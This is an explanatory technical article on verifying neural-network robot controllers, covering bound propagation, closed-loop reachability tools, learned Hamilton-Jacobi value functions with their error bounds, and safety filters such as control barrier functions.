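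Verifying a network means determining whether any input in a given range produces an output that breaks a requirement. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which Sasaki and colleagues cite as a reason why very large networks are hard to verify. Running the network on a bad input is enough to confirm it, but finding one can be hard because neurons can compute logical operations. If *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) is 1 exactly when both are 1, and 1 − *a* swaps 0 and 1. A network can therefore encode any logical formula, so a fast method that worked for every network could also decide whether any such formula can be true, which is the classic NP-complete problem. As with motion planning, this is a worst-case result, and a particular network may be easy to verify.

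### Bounding the output

The simplest method pushes a range of values through the network, one neuron at a time. Suppose a robot drives down a corridor at 1.5 m/s and slows down when it drifts off the centreline. Its distance to the right of the centreline is *x*, between −1 and 1 metre, and a network with two neurons reduces its speed by

*r* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

To prove that the robot never reverses, an engineer must show that *r* never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives a range of 0 to 2 for *r* and the proof fails. But *r* never exceeds 1, because the two neurons are never on at the same time. Interval arithmetic can't account for this because it computes a separate range for each neuron.

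CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input by enclosing it between two straight lines. If *z* can range from a negative number *l* to a positive number *u*, then

α*z* ≤ ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*),

where α can be any slope from 0 to 1. In the corridor example, the upper lines are (*x* + 1)/2 and (1 − *x*)/2. When the program adds them, *x* cancels and leaves *r* ≤ 1, which is exactly right. The robot therefore always drives forward at 0.5 m/s or more.

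The lower bound on *r* depends on the slopes chosen for the lower lines. If both neurons use the same slope, *x* cancels again and *r* ≥ 0, which is also exact. With a slope of 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, the bound is only *r* ≥ *x*, which allows *r* to be as low as −1. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes automatically to get the tightest bound it can.

In a deeper network, the program starts at the output and works backward, replacing each layer with its lines until only the inputs remain in the formula. It also needs *l* and *u* for every hidden neuron, which it can find by applying the same procedure to the part of the network before that neuron. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) likens the time for one such pass to that of the backward pass used in training. A pass is therefore fast enough to repeat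 many thousands of times.

### Splitting when the bounds are too loose

Linear bounds are often inexact. Suppose the last layer of another network turns an urgency score *s*, between −1 and 1, into a braking command:

*b* = ReLU(*s* + 0.5) − ReLU(*s* − 0.5).

The command rises from 0 to 1 m/s² and then stays there. To prove that the command never exceeds the 1 m/s² the brakes can deliver, the engineer needs the bound *b* ≤ 1. Interval arithmetic gives 1.5, and the best choice of slopes gives 1.125, so neither is enough.

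The program can split the range at *s* = 0. In the lower half, the second neuron is always off and the bound is 0.5. In the upper half, the first neuron is always on, and a slope of 1 for the second neuron gives a bound of exactly 1. Both halves pass, so the proof is complete.

Branch-and-bound repeats this step. The program computes bounds for each piece, discards the pieces that pass, searches the others for a counterexample, and splits them again if it finds none. It can split a piece by dividing the range of an input or by treating a neuron's on and off states as separate cases. α,β-CROWN processes tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. In principle, branch-and-bound can settle any such question about a ReLU network, because fixing the on-off state of every neuron leaves only linear formulas. But the number of pieces can double with each round of splitting, so the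 program may reach its time limit first.

### How large are the networks?

The annual competition VNN-COMP compares these tools on networks in isolation. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,618 problems on 553 networks. The largest network is an image classifier with 138 million parameters (numbers set by training). Its 18 problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. Its inclusion reflects what researchers would like to verify and is not evidence that the tools can solve these problems.

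The networks for control problems are much smaller. The one for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, has 13,000 parameters and five inputs. The network in a benchmark on the stability of a simplified drone has 275.

The scoring rules are meant to discourage unsound tools. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. When tools give different answers, a claimed violation counts only if the tool supplies an input that causes it. Earlier editions allowed such inputs to miss the stated limits by a small tolerance, so two tools could in principle give opposite answers and both be right. In 2026 the organisers required the inputs to satisfy the original limits exactly.

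Under these rules, a false proof goes undetected if nobody finds a counterexample. This matters because the verifiers are large programs that have not been proved correct, unlike KeYmaera X, where a small core checks every step. α,β-CROWN won in 2026, and second place went to Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. A high score over thousands of problems is good evidence that a verifier works, but it is still testing.

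### Closing the loop

A proof about the network's commands does not by itself show where the robot will go, because each command changes the state that the network receives a fraction of a second later. The robot and its neural controller form a neural feedback system, which the verifier has to follow up to the time horizon. If the verifier overestimates the possible states at one step, the network's input range at the next step is too large, which usually makes the range of commands too large as well.

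The error can grow even when the controller is very good. Suppose a robot starts at an offset *x* within 10 centimetres of the centreline, and at every step its network commands a move *u* = −0.5*x*, which takes it halfway back. A separate network verifier would report only that *u* lies between −5 and 5 centimetres. From these two ranges alone, a dynamics verifier has to allow for a robot that is 10 centimetres to the right and moves 5 further right. The computed set grows to 15 centimetres either side of the centreline after one step and 5.8 metres after ten, when the real robot is within a tenth of a millimetre of it.

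The solution is to pass on the relation *u* = −0.5*x* instead of just the range of *u*. The new position is then 0.5*x*, and the set shrinks as it should. CORA does this by propagating the same kind of set, a polynomial zonotope, through both the network and the equations of motion. CROWN-Reach computes linear bounds for the network and inserts them into a Taylor model of the motion. This lets it use a fast network verifier, but it has to convert between the two representations at every control step.

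### What the tools verified in 2026

Sasaki and colleagues report how four tools performed on 12 benchmarks with neural controllers. The table shows a selection. All the controllers were small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

| Task | State variables | Hidden neurons | Starting states | Horizon | Verified by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from a braking car | 6 | 100 | Gap of 79 to 100 m, each speed known to within 0.2 m/s | 5 s | All four tools, 0.1 to 3.2 s |
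| Drive a unicycle model to a goal | 4 | 500 | Positions spanning 0.05 units per axis, heading and speed 0.01 | 10 s | JuliaReach 7 s, CORA 8 s, CROWN-Reach 11 s |
| Drive around an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 128 | Positions spanning 0.2 units per axis, exact heading and speed | 6 s | CROWN-Reach 135 s, CORA 412 s |
| Drive around an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 128 | Same as above | 6 s | All four tools, 2 to 33 s |
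| Bring a quadrotor to a set height | 12 | 192 | Positions and velocities spanning 0.8 units per axis, exact tilt and rotation | 5 s | CORA 33 s, CROWN-Reach 3,466 s |
| Keep a docking spacecraft below a speed limit | 4 | 512 | Positions spanning 36 m per axis, velocities 0.56 m/s | 40 s | None |

The times are impressive, but most of the starting sets are small. In the unicycle task, which models a simple car, a floor of 10 by 10 units contains 40,000 squares of the size used. Covering every heading and all speeds up to 1.5, both in steps of 0.01, would require about 3.8 billion starting sets. At seven seconds each, verifying them all on one computer would take more than 800 years. An engineer could shorten this by using many computers, and larger sets where the problem is easier, but the proof in the table covers only a tiny fraction of the states such a vehicle might start from.

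The developers also shrink the starting set when a proof fails. JuliaReach could not verify the quadrotor task as stated, but it succeeded when the range of each of the six uncertain variables was a hundred times narrower, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume. To verify a task of balancing a pole on a cart, CORA needed a starting set 40% as wide in each of four dimensions, or about 2.6% of the volume. The controller in that task acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so errors can build up over 500 steps.

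The docking task is difficult even though its equations of motion are linear. The speed limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft, so the boundary of the failure set is curved. There is also very little room for error, since in one corner of the starting set the craft moves at 0.396 m/s and the limit is 0.403 m/s. JuliaReach verified the task after its developers halved the range of starting velocities.

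Training can make a controller much easier to verify. In the obstacle task, one network was trained on sets of nearby states and another of the same size on single states. CORA verified the first in 2.3 seconds, about 180 times faster than the second. An engineer who wants a proof should therefore plan for it before training.

The proofs also depend on how the benchmark models timing. Most tools assume the network gives a command and holds it until the next reading, but immrax assumes the command changes continuously. On a single-pendulum task, the other three tools proved the controller meets its requirement, while immrax found a violation. Both answers can be correct because the two versions of the system behave differently, so an engineer has to find out which version matches the real robot.

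### Treating the network and the robot as one function

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) introduced a verifier called CLIPPER that puts the controller and the robot's motion into a single chain of calculations. Methods like CROWN already treat networks as such a chain, but they bound complicated equations of motion by breaking them into simple operations. CLIPPER instead encloses a whole nonlinear term, such as speed times the cosine of the heading, between two planes. The usual linear bounds can then pass through many control steps and still express how a later state depends on the starting state.

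CLIPPER normally begins by putting a box around the possible states after each step, which takes less computation but discards the links between variables and between steps. If the boxes are too large for a proof, it computes bounds across several steps at once. It can also split the possible states partway through a run, as well as at the start. On two benchmarks, this made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only at the start, with the same number of pieces.

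Of the 12 benchmark requirements, eight were true and four turned out to be false. CLIPPER certified six of the true ones and computed reachable sets for the four false ones, so it handled 10 in total. CORA, the next best, handled eight. CLIPPER was usually the fastest on the problems it solved, but CORA was faster on the unicycle and obstacle tasks. When a vehicle turns, the set of possible states rotates, and CLIPPER's boxes then overestimate that set (the wrapping effect).

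None of the compared tools could verify the 12-variable quadrotor, although CORA and CROWN-Reach did so in the competition. These results don't contradict each other, because Akinwande and colleagues tested all the tools in discrete time, where the robot's state changes in jumps, and this makes the quadrotor a different mathematical system. They also had to modify CROWN-Reach, which has no discrete-time mode, and it then failed on several tasks that it had verified in continuous time. The comparison therefore supports CLIPPER as a discrete-time verifier, but does not show that it would beat the others on the original continuous-time problems.

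Discrete time also weakens what a proof guarantees about a real robot. In the simplified model, the robot keeps its starting speed throughout each step. This overestimated how far the braking robot travels, which was safe, but it underestimates how far an accelerating robot travels. A discrete-time proof therefore needs an extra margin to cover both this error and collisions between steps.

CLIPPER never needed to split a neuron on these benchmarks, where the equations of motion caused most of the error. In the unicycle task, only seven of the 500 neurons could be either on or off in the program's first pass, leaving at most 128 on/off patterns. Small starting sets help because a network is more likely to be linear over a narrow range of states. Larger networks or wider ranges could make the neurons the main problem again.

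### Working from both ends

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines the forward calculation with backward sets for the given controller, so the forward calculation can stop early. To prove that a robot reaches its goal, FABRIC computes a set of states from which the controller is certain to reach it within the last few steps. The proof is complete if the forward set lies entirely inside this set. To prove that the robot avoids a collision, FABRIC computes every state from which the controller might soon cause one, and checks that the forward set contains none of them.

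An over-approximation is enough to prove that the robot avoids collisions, but it would be unsound for proving that the robot reaches its goal. The goal proof needs an under-approximation, which may omit some states that certainly lead to the goal but must not include any that miss it.

Going backward through a network is hard because a ReLU turns every negative sum into zero, so the original sum can't be recovered from a zero output. FABRIC starts with the whole region where the robot might operate, uses an optimisation solver to find the smallest box that could contain the earlier states, and repeats the calculation inside that box. To find states that certainly reach the goal, it can sample points from the box, propose a smaller box, and check with a forward calculation that every state in the smaller box reaches the goal.

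For the unicycle with a 500-neuron controller, FABRIC replaced the last three of 50 forward steps with backward ones, which cut the time to prove both properties from 1,158 seconds to 521. With 1,000 neurons, the time fell from 2,928 seconds to 793. But on an easier problem, a cart on a spring, the extra work raised the time from about 2 seconds to 17, and for a rotating aircraft with six state variables, it nearly doubled the total time. Backward sets are worth trying when the forward calculation is slow, but they do not remove the underlying growth in computation time.

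### Controllers that use a camera

All these controllers receive the state as a few numbers. If a network receives camera images instead, verifying it requires a description of the images the camera could produce in each state. Many VNN-COMP problems let every pixel vary slightly around a recorded image, which covers some sensor noise but not the way the image changes when the camera is half a metre closer to an obstacle.

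Researchers therefore train a second network to imitate the camera. It takes the robot's state and a few latent variables, which represent things like lighting and background, and generates an image. The usual type is a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN), which is trained to produce images that another network cannot distinguish from real ones. Connecting the image generator to the controller gives a single network from state to command, with only a few inputs. For example, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an aircraft taxiing controller whose combined network takes two state variables and two latent variables.

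Akinwande and colleagues also tried CLIPPER on an automatic emergency brake from work by Cai, Fan and Bak. The state consists of the distance to an obstacle and the vehicle's speed, as with the robot in front of the wall. The generator has four latent variables, each between -0.01 and 0.01, which can change at every control step. Cai, Fan and Bak had divided the possible states into 10,000 cells and connected copies of the network to cover several control steps at once. They could cover at most three steps because each copy makes the combined network larger. For 3,868 cells, they found neither a collision in simulation nor a proof of safety.

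CLIPPER settled 1,116 of those cells and left 2,752 unsettled, more than a quarter of the original grid. Some of the proofs did not have to analyse the network. Even if the controller never brakes, drag slows the vehicle at a known rate, so a cell is safe if the obstacle is farther away than the vehicle could roll. The rest of the calculation took a lot of computation. The image experiments ran for 120 hours on a powerful graphics processor, which is a long time for a vehicle with two state variables and linear equations of motion.

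A successful proof covers every image that the generator can produce within the chosen limits, so verification can reveal dangerous mistakes that a limited set of test images would miss. But the proof does not cover real images that the generator cannot produce, such as one with glare or an unfamiliar type of vehicle. Widening the limits on the latent variables may not help, because the generator may never have learned to show glare. An engineer has to compare the generator with the real camera, and a finite number of comparisons gives only statistical evidence, as it does for brakes.

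### The distance to current robot policies

The quadrotor controller in the competition has about 9,300 parameters. OpenVLA, an open-source policy from 2024 that turns camera images and written instructions into robot arm movements, has about 7 billion, roughly 750,000 times as many. To verify five seconds of flight, the tools had to analyze the quadrotor's controller 50 times, once for each command. Doing the same with OpenVLA would mean analyzing a network of 7 billion parameters 50 times, and would also require a model of the camera.

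The type of network also affects how hard it is to verify. OpenVLA is a transformer, a type of network in which the input itself determines which of its parts are combined. This involves multiplying quantities that all depend on the input, and these products are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU is. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark with two image transformers that its developers made shallow and narrow so that verification tools could handle them. The networks have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and classify about 60% of images correctly. The verification problems allow each pixel to change by just one brightness level out of 255.

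Parameter count alone does not determine whether a network can be verified, as the seven undecided neurons in the unicycle task show. A much larger network might be just as easy to verify if it behaves almost linearly over the states in question. But a proof for a useful robot has to cover wide ranges of states and images over many control steps, and the bounds tend to loosen as the ranges or the number of steps grow. Akinwande and colleagues say that solvers cannot yet handle the networks and dynamics of real autonomous systems. For now, direct verification suits small networks that take a few reliable measurements as input, such as a low-level controller that carries out commands from a large unverified planner.

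## Can neural networks learn the safe set without losing the guarantee?

The networks in the previous section steer the robot. A network can also replace the grid in Hamilton-Jacobi analysis and compute the value function. A grid for the ten-variable drone would need 480 petabytes, while a typical network has fewer than a million parameters and fits into about 3 megabytes. But the network only approximates the value function, and ordinary training does nothing to prevent errors that classify unsafe states as safe.

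### Training on the equation

Networks usually learn from correct answers, but nobody can compute the correct values for a ten-variable drone, so *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) trains a network on the Hamilton-Jacobi equation itself. The network takes a state and a horizon *T* and returns a value. At each training step, a program draws random states and horizons, computes how far the network is from satisfying the equation at each one (the residual), and adjusts the parameters to shrink these residuals. It also trains the network to match the clearance ℓ at *T* = 0, because otherwise a constant function could satisfy the equation.

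This needs no grid, since the program finds the gradients by differentiating the network rather than by comparing neighbouring nodes. The gradients have to be accurate, though, so DeepReach uses sine activation functions. ReLU networks represent a curved value function poorly because their gradient is constant on each linear piece. On Air3D, ReLU and two other common activation functions gave mean squared errors about ten times as high as sine did.

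Training time depends more on how complicated the value function is than on the number of variables. Training on Air3D, which has three variables, took 16 hours on one graphics processor. When Bansal and Tomlin described the same game with six variables, training took 17 hours and was about as accurate. A nine-variable game with two evaders and one pursuer took 20 hours. In that game, the network found states from which the pursuer can force the evaders to hit each other, which analyzing each pair of vehicles separately would miss. Bansal and Tomlin suspect that the value functions of many common robots have a simple structure that a network can exploit, but they do not expect their method to overcome exponential growth in general.

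### What a small average error can hide

On Air3D, DeepReach's mean squared error was about 0.0001 relative to a grid solution. This corresponds to a typical error of 0.01, compared with a collision distance of 0.25. The network still misclassified 0.43% of the states by volume. Near the boundary of the safe set, the true value is close to zero, so a small error can change its sign and so misclassify the state.

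An average can also hide large errors. An error of 0.3 at one state in a thousand adds only 0.00009 to the mean squared error. These states may be rare in a random sample but still be the ones that matter, such as those where the robot is heading straight for an obstacle.

One remedy is to train more on states near the boundary. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) compute trajectories that only just stay safe and add them to the training data. For a racing car with eight state variables, training converged faster and the car failed less often. The added data makes errors less likely where they do most harm, but doesn't rule them out.

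### Why fitting the equation can be optimistic

Jang and Xiao show that the equation itself introduces a bias. They prove that if there is no disturbance, a function that matches the clearance at *T* = 0 and satisfies the equation everywhere except at creases is never below the true value. Any error in the function therefore overstates safety.

A drone shows how this can happen. It flies at 1.5 m/s toward a wall that is too wide to get around, and it can move sideways at up to 0.5 m/s. Moving sideways doesn't help, so with a gap *g* the true value is

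*V* = *g* − 1.5*T*.

Now let *y* be the drone's sideways position and consider the function

*W* = *g* − 1.5*T* + max(0, *T* − 2|*y*|).

It also satisfies the equation away from its creases. But for a drone at *y* = 0, 1 metre from the wall, with a one-second horizon, *W* is +0.5 and the true value is −0.5. *W* has a ridge at *y* = 0, as if the drone could reach safety by flying to that line, although the wall is the same everywhere.

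A real network is smooth and would round off the ridge, leaving a large residual on the rounded part. If that part is a strip 1 millimetre wide in a region 2 metres across, only one random sample in 2,000 lands on it. The average residual can therefore be very small even when the network classifies a state that leads to a collision as safe.

The theorem describes a perfect fit, which no training run achieves, so it does not mean that every trained network is too optimistic. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (Lin and Bansal, 2022) found that one well-trained DeepReach network was slightly too cautious. But when Jang and Xiao trained their own network only to satisfy the equation, it produced false-safe states, and up to 0.14% of its simulated runs ended in a collision.

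### Training from the cautious side

Jang and Xiao replace the equation with two one-sided conditions:

- *W* never exceeds the clearance ℓ.
- Wherever *W* is at least zero, *H* − ∂*W*/∂*T* is not negative.

If both hold everywhere, every state with *W* ≥ 0 is safe. The control that achieves the maximum in *H* keeps *W* from falling, as with the true value function. Since the clearance is always at least *W*, the clearance cannot become negative.

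For the braking robot on a dry floor, the true value for an unlimited horizon is *g* − *v*²/2. The more cautious function *g* − *v*²/1.6 gives *H* = 0.25*v*, so it meets the second condition with some margin. The optimistic function *g* − *v*²/2.5 gives *H* = −0.2*v* and fails. The conditions therefore allow only cautious errors. Training also pushes *W* as high as the conditions permit, to keep the network from being needlessly cautious.

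The network's output is the clearance minus a quantity that cannot be negative, so its structure satisfies the first condition, apart from a slight smoothing of the clearance. The second condition is only a training target. A program penalises violations, searches for the worst ones and trains the network on them again. The condition still failed in about 0.08% of two million new test cases, compared with 0.22% without the search.

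The network also takes the obstacles as inputs, which makes it a conditioned value function, so it doesn't need retraining when the obstacles are rearranged. Jang and Xiao simulate a car that drives at 0.6 m/s, and they check safety one second ahead. They cap the clearance at 0.2 metres, which leaves the safe set unchanged but means that an obstacle more than 0.8 metres away cannot affect the value. The network's inputs therefore only have to describe nearby obstacles, as up to six discs. If there are more than six, a program merges pairs into larger discs that cover both.

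### Results on a car and a drone

Jang and Xiao compared their network with six other methods on a car that steers at a fixed speed. For this three-variable problem, a grid solution shows which states are truly safe. In the nine kinds of scene with at most six discs nearby, their network correctly classified an average of 96.7% to 99.9% of the safe states. It classified no unsafe states as safe beyond the grid's own error, and none of its simulated runs ended in a collision. Each of the other methods classified some unsafe states as safe in at least some scenes. In each of these methods' worst settings, 0.6% to 14.6% of runs ended in a collision.

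The drawbacks of merging discs were clearer in more crowded scenes. The network labelled only 86% of the safe states as safe with eight discs, and 88% in large cluttered scenes. One cluttered scene also contained false-safe states, all in places where a merged disc was larger than any in the training data. A simple check on the inputs would have flagged them. With eight discs, two of 48,000 runs began in states correctly labelled safe but ended in a collision because the control derived from the network was wrong.

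For the ten-variable drone, Jang and Xiao had no grid solution to compare with, so they tried 1,027 fixed sequences of commands from each state and counted the state as safe if at least one sequence avoided every obstacle. The table gives the percentage of these safe states that each method classified as safe, followed by the percentage of runs from states the method classified as safe that ended in a collision. PCR+ExactBC is an earlier network that also takes the obstacles as inputs.

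| Scenes | Jang and Xiao | PCR+ExactBC | DeepReach, trained on each scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few spheres | 99.5%, 0.004% | 99.8%, 0.05% | 100%, 0.10% |
| Many spheres | 79.3%, 0.16% | 99.0%, 0.60% | 99.7%, 0.29% |
| Room nine times larger | 96.4%, 0.025% | 97.8%, 0.18% | 99.8%, 13.2% |

The one-sided network collided least in every setting, but among many spheres it excluded a fifth of the safe states. Its collisions were more common near obstacles, at 0.3% to 0.5% of runs that began within half a metre of a sphere. DeepReach's result in the large room is partly due to its training budget, which was the same as in the small rooms. Nearly all the states it labelled safe there did have a manoeuvre that avoids collision, but its control did not always find it and collided from 13% of them.

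These results are encouraging, but they cover only one second of motion without disturbance. Jang and Xiao also state that "No formal soundness is asserted", because training does not guarantee the second condition.

### More variables, and no true solution to compare with

Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) handled up to 80 state variables in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*. Their program chooses a command by comparing the network's values after the largest and smallest possible commands and picking the better one, without using the network's gradients. It also splits the time horizon into shorter stretches and trains a separate network for each, starting with the last.

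The 80-variable test system has one uncontrolled component and 79 controlled ones. It splits into simple parts, so its true solution is known. The trained neural network gave a favourable label to about 2.1% of the states that should have been labelled unfavourable. This shows that the training can work with 80 inputs, but a robot whose 80 variables all affect one another could be much harder.

Feng and colleagues had no true solution to check the network against for a 13-variable drone that has to fly through a gate, so they simulated the drone from random states under the network's own control and compared the outcomes with the network's labels. The network had labelled 0.14% of the failed runs safe and 20% of the successful ones unsafe.

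This kind of test measures whether the labels agree with the network's own control. Without a disturbance, a successful run proves that the starting state is safe in the model up to the horizon, apart from numerical error. A failed run does not prove the state unsafe, because a better controller might have succeeded. With a disturbance, a successful run shows safety only against the disturbance simulated, and a worse one may exist.

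Longer horizons also make a network's predictions harder to check. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict whether a humanoid robot would fall or be hit by an obstacle. They judged the predictions against recordings of limited length, and assumed that a robot that was safe at the end of a recording would stay safe. They acknowledge that this can bias the labels.

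Derajić tested learned value functions on real ground and aerial robots, where they avoided collisions better than methods based on distance or hand-designed rules, especially when the obstacles moved. His networks learn only a non-negative correction, which is subtracted from the measured clearance. The safe set therefore never includes a state inside a detected obstacle, however large the network's error. But it can still include states from which a collision is unavoidable. For example, when the braking robot is 0.9 metres from the wall at 1.5 m/s, the right correction is 1.125. A network that outputs 0.8 would give a value of +0.1 and create a false-safe state.

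Jang and Xiao compared a method of this type by Derajić and co-authors, after having to adapt it to their scenes. It correctly labelled at least 98.8% of the safe states in the nine less crowded settings, but it also labelled some unsafe states as safe in every scene. In his dissertation, Derajić also replaces the grid solutions used for training with a search over sequences of extreme commands, which extends his approach to robots with up to 13 state variables.

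Feng and colleagues tried their approach on a small radio-controlled car, using a network that takes an image of the track as input. The car completed ten laps without a collision when the network could override its controller. Without the override, it had three collisions in the first lap. These short trials suggest that learned value functions can be useful on real robots.

### Proving a bound on the error

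As with a grid, a safety margin restores the guarantee only if someone has proved a bound on the error. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, derive such a bound from the residual. Suppose the network's error at *T* = 0 is at most ε₁, and its residual is at most ε₂ at every state and every moment. Then its value differs from the true one by at most

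ε = ε₁ + ε₂*T*.

The engineer can therefore use ε as the margin. It grows with the horizon because small residuals can add up over time.

The difficult part is showing that the residual is small at every state, including those not sampled in training. Solanki and colleagues use the SMT solver dReal to search for a state where the residual exceeds the limit. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the bound holds. If it reports one, the program retrains the network with extra samples nearby. This search would also find the false ridge in the drone example, however narrow.

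Solanki and colleagues demonstrated this on a system with two variables, position and speed, and a network with 16 neurons. Proving that the network's value was within 0.3 of the true value took 23 minutes. When they tightened the limit to 0.27, the solver found a counterexample within 22 seconds, and after more training the proof took 46 minutes. The tightest bound they proved was 0.243, which took another 92 minutes. If the same bound applied to the robot in front of the wall, the robot would have to stay an extra 24 centimetres away. The networks in DeepReach have about 1,500 neurons, and Solanki and colleagues say the solver limits the size of network they can handle.

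Small ReLU networks allow an exact check of the one-sided conditions. The gradient is constant on each linear piece, so the check becomes one fairly simple problem per piece, plus a check where the pieces meet. For example, the function

*W* = *g* − 0.5 [ReLU(*v*) + ReLU(*v* − 0.5) + ReLU(*v* − 1)]

needs only three neurons. Between speeds of 1 and 1.5 m/s, it falls by 1.5 for each m/s of speed. Full braking therefore gives *H* = 1.5 − *v*, which is never negative in that range. The slower pieces pass in the same way, so the proof covers every speed up to 1.5 m/s. The price is that the robot needs a gap of 1.5 metres at that speed instead of 1.125. More neurons would reduce this excess but create more pieces to check. Jang and Xiao cite two projects, by Zhang and co-authors and by Yang and co-authors, that combine verification of this kind with training. Each run of those methods deals with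 one fixed problem, whereas a conditioned network would need a proof for every arrangement of obstacles.

### Certifying a network by sampling

Lin and Bansal's method works for networks of any size, but it gives a statistical guarantee. A program draws random states that the network labels safe and simulates the robot from each one under the network's control. If any run ends in a collision, the program raises the value a state needs to count as safe until all the failed states are excluded. It then repeats the test on new samples until one produces no collisions.

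The strength of the result depends on the size of that last sample. Suppose that more than 0.1% of the states in the claimed set were unsafe. A random state from the set would then pass with a probability of less than 0.999, and 13,809 independent states would all pass with a probability of less than

0.999¹³⁸⁰⁹ ≈ 0.000001.

If all 13,809 runs are safe, we can say with 99.9999% confidence that at most 0.1% of the claimed set is unsafe. (Each extra round gives the program another chance to pass by luck, so four rounds could raise the risk of a misleading sample from one in a million to four in a million.) This calculation follows a theorem in Lin and Bansal's second paper on the subject, *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023). The formula in their first paper would require 29,632 runs. They actually used 75,683, which by that formula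 reduces the chance of a misleading sample to one in 10¹⁶.

The number of runs does not depend on the number of state variables, so the method is as easy to apply to a nine-variable problem as to a three-variable one. However, the correction shrinks the safe set. For three vehicles avoiding each other, it removed 26% of the states that the network had classified as safe. A few bad states can force a large correction, because the program raises the threshold everywhere. The second paper therefore allows some failures in the sample. In the three-vehicle problem, lowering the certified safety level from 99.999% to 99.974% increased the certified share of the state space from 56% to 81%.

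The correction also makes the comparison between networks fairer, since it removes more states from an optimistic network. After Jang and Xiao applied it to the drone, their network's safe set still covered 78% of all states in the large room, compared with 69% for PCR+ExactBC and 4% for DeepReach. But PCR+ExactBC covered more in the small room, with 92% against 89% when there were few spheres and 61% against 50% when there were many. The advantage of one-sided training on the drone is therefore less clear than the collision rates suggest.

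Showing that at most 0.1% of the set is unsafe is much weaker than showing that every state in it is safe. The 0.1% bound allows false-safe states anywhere in the set, so they could all lie around one doorway. The percentage refers to states drawn at random from the set, but a robot visits some states constantly and others never. If it used that doorway on every trip, it would meet false-safe states far more often than once in a thousand. A controller that makes full use of the safe set will also often bring the robot close to the set's boundary, where errors are most likely.

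Lin and Bansal also leave the worst-case disturbance out of their tests and list it as future work. About 1.4 billion simulated runs would all have to be safe to support, with the same confidence, the rate of one in 100 million that Liu cites.

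## Can a verified safety filter make an unverified learned controller safe?

A policy like OpenVLA is far too large to verify, but engineers can put a small verified component, called a safety filter, between the policy and the motors. The filter passes on safe commands and changes or replaces unsafe ones. The fallback scheme for automated cars and the monitors that KeYmaera X derives from proofs are both safety filters.

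The proof shows that from any state in the safe set, the filter's output keeps the robot in that set, whatever command the filter receives. This holds for commands from a well-trained network, a badly trained one or an operator trying to cause a crash, so engineers can retrain or replace the policy without repeating the proof. They still have to make sure that every command passes through the filter and that the filter responds in time.

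### Three filters for the braking robot

Suppose the robot is 2 metres from the wall and driving at 1.5 m/s, and a learned policy commands it to accelerate at 0.5 m/s². Three common filter designs would respond differently.

A switching filter applies the safe control from Hamilton-Jacobi analysis only once the value *V* reaches zero. Here *V* is 0.875, so the filter passes the command and the robot accelerates. This design interferes as little as possible, but it lets the robot drive at full speed until the last moment and then makes it brake as hard as it can. The filter also has to check *V* almost continuously. If it checked only every half second, the robot would be too close to stop by the next check. It would be 1.19 metres from the wall, moving at 1.75 m/s, and would need 1.53 metres to stop.

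A control barrier function makes the intervention more gradual. Let *h* be a function of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. Forbidding *h* to fall at all would be safe, but the robot could then never drive toward the wall at a steady speed. The barrier condition instead limits how fast *h* may fall, and the limit gets stricter near the edge:

rate of change of *h* ≥ −α*h*.

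The engineer chooses the positive constant α. The condition is enough because it keeps the product of *h* and e^(α*t*) from decreasing. The product's rate of change is e^(α*t*) times (rate of change of *h* + α*h*), which is never negative if the condition holds. So *h* at time *t* is at least its starting value times e^(−α*t*), which means it can shrink toward zero but cannot become negative.

For the braking robot on a dry floor, we can use *h* = *g* − *v*²/2. The gap shrinks at the rate *v* and *v*²/2 grows at the rate *vu*, so *h* changes at the rate −*v* − *vu*. The barrier condition becomes

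*u* ≤ α*h*/*v* − 1.

With α = 1, the limit is 0.875/1.5 − 1, or −0.42, so the filter replaces the commanded acceleration with gentle braking at 0.42 m/s². With α = 2 it would allow an acceleration of 0.17 m/s², and with α = 5 it would pass the command unchanged. At the edge of the safe set, where *h* is zero, the filter brakes fully whatever the value of α. If the floor might be wet, the engineer can use *h* = *g* − *v*²/1.6 and assume the worst disturbance. With α = 1, the filter then brakes at 0.68 m/s².

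A robot with several motors usually has many commands that satisfy the condition. The filter picks the one closest to the policy's command *u*ₚ:

minimise |*u* − *u*ₚ|², subject to ∇*h*·*f*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −α*h* and the limits on *u*.

If the control enters the equations of motion linearly, this is a quadratic program, which computers can solve within each control step.

A predictive filter searches for a sequence of commands that ends in a safe state, such as standing still. It chooses the sequence whose first command is closest to the policy's and keeps the rest as a fallback, as the automated car does. If this filter updates its command every half second and its fallback is full braking, the largest acceleration after which the robot can still stop is 0.14 m/s², so the filter sends that acceleration.

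Weekly and Bayen point out that predictive filters do not need a precomputed tube but rely on tighter modelling assumptions. The two approaches can be combined by requiring only that the planned sequence end outside the tube. Derajić uses learned value functions for this end condition. They helped most when the robot planned only a short way ahead, which makes sense because the end condition then has to account for more of the future.

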